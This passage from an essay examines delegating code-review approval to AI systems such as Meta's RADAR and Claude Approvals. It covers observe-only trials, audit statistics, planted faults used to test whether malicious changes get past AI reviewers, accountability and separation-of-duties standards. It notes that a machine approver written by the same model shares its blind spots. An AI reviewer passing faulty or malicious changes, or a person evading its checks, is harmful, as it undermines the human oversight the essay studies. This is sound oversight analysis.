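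Meta also relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer. But they support this with the same overall ratios, not with separate figures for before and after the threshold moved. Those ratios cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but the paper doesn't describe how they reached that conclusion.

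The paper's claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be literally true, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. If changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%.

### Observe-only mode, random audits and planted faults

A team can test a policy before letting the machine approve anything. In observe-only mode, the machine records what it would have approved while people still review every change. Anthropic recommends that most customers of Claude Approvals start this way. The team can then look at the changes that the machine would have approved but people sent back.

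Observe-only mode also shows whether a policy is too strict to be useful. Assembled's policy team reviewed every pull request in the first phase and compared its decisions with the system's. The team found that many of its restrictions added little safety and rejected so many pull requests that engineers would have stopped using the system. Wang describes a small group of testers who reported both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections.

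Agreement between people and the machine is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who rubber-stamp will agree with almost every approval, including the false ones. The machine's verdicts should stay hidden until reviewers have decided, because they may otherwise influence the decisions they are being compared with. Observe-only mode also can't show how authors will behave once they have a reason to write changes that fit the policy.

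After the policy goes live, people can audit a random sample of approved changes. If a share p of these changes has a serious defect, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of machine-approved changes had serious defects, the chance of finding none in 300 audits would be about 5%. A team that finds none in 300 audits can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For any large number of audits that find no serious defects, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of audits.

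| Audits without a serious defect | Highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the number of merges and on what the defects do. Across as many merges as RADAR had made, a 1% rate would mean more than 3,000 serious defects. If the audit finds one defect in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

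The calculation assumes that auditors find every serious defect in the changes they examine. If they find only 60%, the limit after 300 clean audits is about 1.7%. To be useful, an audit therefore has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, and auditors should run the code and look beyond the diff.

The sample also has to represent the changes in question. If 270 of the 300 audited changes are help pages and 30 are product changes, the team learns very little about the product changes, whose defect rate could still be 9.5%. Clinton reports that people at Anthropic review a "risk-weighted sample" of automated approvals. This is a good way to find defects because it focuses review where they are likely, but to estimate the overall defect rate, the team has to correct for oversampling riskier changes.

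Planted faults test the reviewer directly, whereas a low defect rate among help pages may be no evidence of its quality, as the base-rate calculation showed. According to Clinton, Anthropic's security team tries to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers. A reviewer that stops all 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of similar faults. Some planted faults should also test how changes are sorted, such as a change in the help-page folder that alters how customers log in.

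Both tests need repeating when the policy or the model changes, because a new model may miss faults that the old one caught. To judge whether delegation lets through more defects, the auditors should also examine similar changes that people approved, without knowing whether a person or the machine approved each one. A 1% defect rate among machine-approved changes would be a reason to stop delegating if the rate for people were 0.2%, but to continue if it were 3%.

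### Who is accountable when nobody read the change

Companies that let a machine approve code tend to say that a person is still accountable. Osmani, Lunt and Wang's post has a section called "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it. But being responsible can mean having to repair the damage, having to explain how it happened, or deserving the blame, and not having read the code affects each of these differently.

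An engineer can repair a bug in code she never read, but it will take longer, and explaining it is harder. Clinton writes that Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, so that people can trace the decision afterwards. The log can't give them the understanding they would have gained by reading the code.

It is only fair to blame an engineer for a mistake she could have prevented. Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* argues that an engineer whose only role is to approve the code at the end has responsibility without control. By then the code exists, and rejecting it feels like holding everyone up. The article argues that the accountable person should be involved when the team defines the task and instructs the agent.

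Under delegated approval, the people who write the policy have much of the control. If a machine approves a help page that misstates the delivery rule, the employee who wrote the misstatement should answer for it. If it approves a login change because the policy sorted files badly, whoever wrote the policy and whoever was supposed to audit it are at fault. A manager who doubled the number of changes without paying for audits is also partly at fault. Naming one developer as the owner of every merged change leaves these people out.

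In a survey of technology leaders by CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, 46% said the chief technology officer or the vice president of engineering is responsible for a production failure caused by AI-generated code. Only 7% would hold the developer who shipped the pull request accountable. Just 12% had a dedicated team for governing AI. A senior executive can answer for the policy and its budget, but can't have known about each change.

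### Whether a machine can be the second person

Many organisations require a second person to approve each change, which protects them against mistakes and against a dishonest employee acting alone. A machine approver can help with mistakes, but it protects much less against a dishonest employee who can edit its instructions or use its account, because that person then controls both approvals. GitHub's 2022 setting addressed this risk of one person controlling both.

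A machine's approval may not satisfy an outside standard, even if GitHub counts it. The highest source-code level of SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, requires two trusted persons to agree to each change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a machine can't be one of the two.

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, leaves more room for automated approval. It requires a company to review its custom software before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the result. These conditions apply only to manual reviews, so a company could argue that an automated review meets the standard without them. Its assessor would decide whether to accept that argument.

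At least one company, Mirage Security, has agreed on such a policy with its auditors, Richey May. Its post *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* says that an engineer used to sign off on every pull request. After consulting the auditors, the company let an AI reviewer clear low-risk changes and kept human review for high-risk ones. Auditors therefore don't always insist on a human reader, but one firm's decision doesn't bind another, and Meta keeps its financial-reporting code out of RADAR.

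Anthropic's own training course, *AI in the PR review loop*, is stricter than Claude Ship. It states that separation of duties, the principle that nobody should control a sensitive process alone, holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval. Counting approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's. The course advises teams to give every file a human owner whose approval is required, dismiss approvals after new commits, turn off bypasses, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

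"One human approval" may also come from the change's author. According to @IT, the Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. Spargo reports that customers of Claude Approvals can choose whether the author counts toward the human approvals their policy requires. If the author counts, the only person who approves a change may be the one who asked an agent to write it. That isn't a two-person review, though it may be enough for the shop's help pages.

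### The dispute over delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that there is too much code for people to review carefully. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT. If a company requires a human to approve each change, many of the approvals will be rubber stamps. Delegating approval is more honest, because the record shows that a machine approved the change, and the company can measure how often such approvals are wrong.

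Delegation may also improve the reviews that people still do. At Assembled, merged pull requests with 600 or more lines rose to 3.5 times their earlier number, although the automated approver generally didn't approve them. Wang attributes the increase to reviewers being able to concentrate on large changes once small ones stopped interrupting them all day.

One objection is that the author and the reviewer may share blind spots. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and reported a serious bug in 29 of them. But these are one developer's logs, and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. The logs also don't show how many serious bugs a second review by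 Claude would have found. Assembled uses reviewers from two companies, which should help somewhat, though the evidence that this beats two reviews by one good model is mixed.

Mistakes in a policy also spread further than a reviewer's. A rule that wrongly treats configuration files as documentation lets through every bad configuration change until someone notices, whereas a careless reviewer approves them one at a time. Daily limits like Meta's, gradual releases and switches that turn a feature off all contain the damage, but they work best for failures that show up quickly. A wrong invoice or leaked customer data may go unnoticed for weeks, and turning off the feature doesn't undo the harm.

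Policies also tend to loosen over time. Meta doubled the share of changes that could pass its risk threshold, and Assembled removed restrictions that seemed to achieve little. Both had reasons, since a policy that rejects nearly everything saves no time. But the usual argument for loosening a policy further is a month without incidents, and bugs may exist that haven't surfaced yet. A team can guard against this by deciding beforehand how many clean audits it needs before it loosens a rule, and what result would make it tighten the rule again.

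Reviewers at Assembled may have used the time they saved to read the additional large changes with more concentration, as Wang believes, or they may have approved them more readily because everything else was moving faster. Wang's figures don't show which happened, since the company hasn't published a separate count of the defects that escaped from the large changes.
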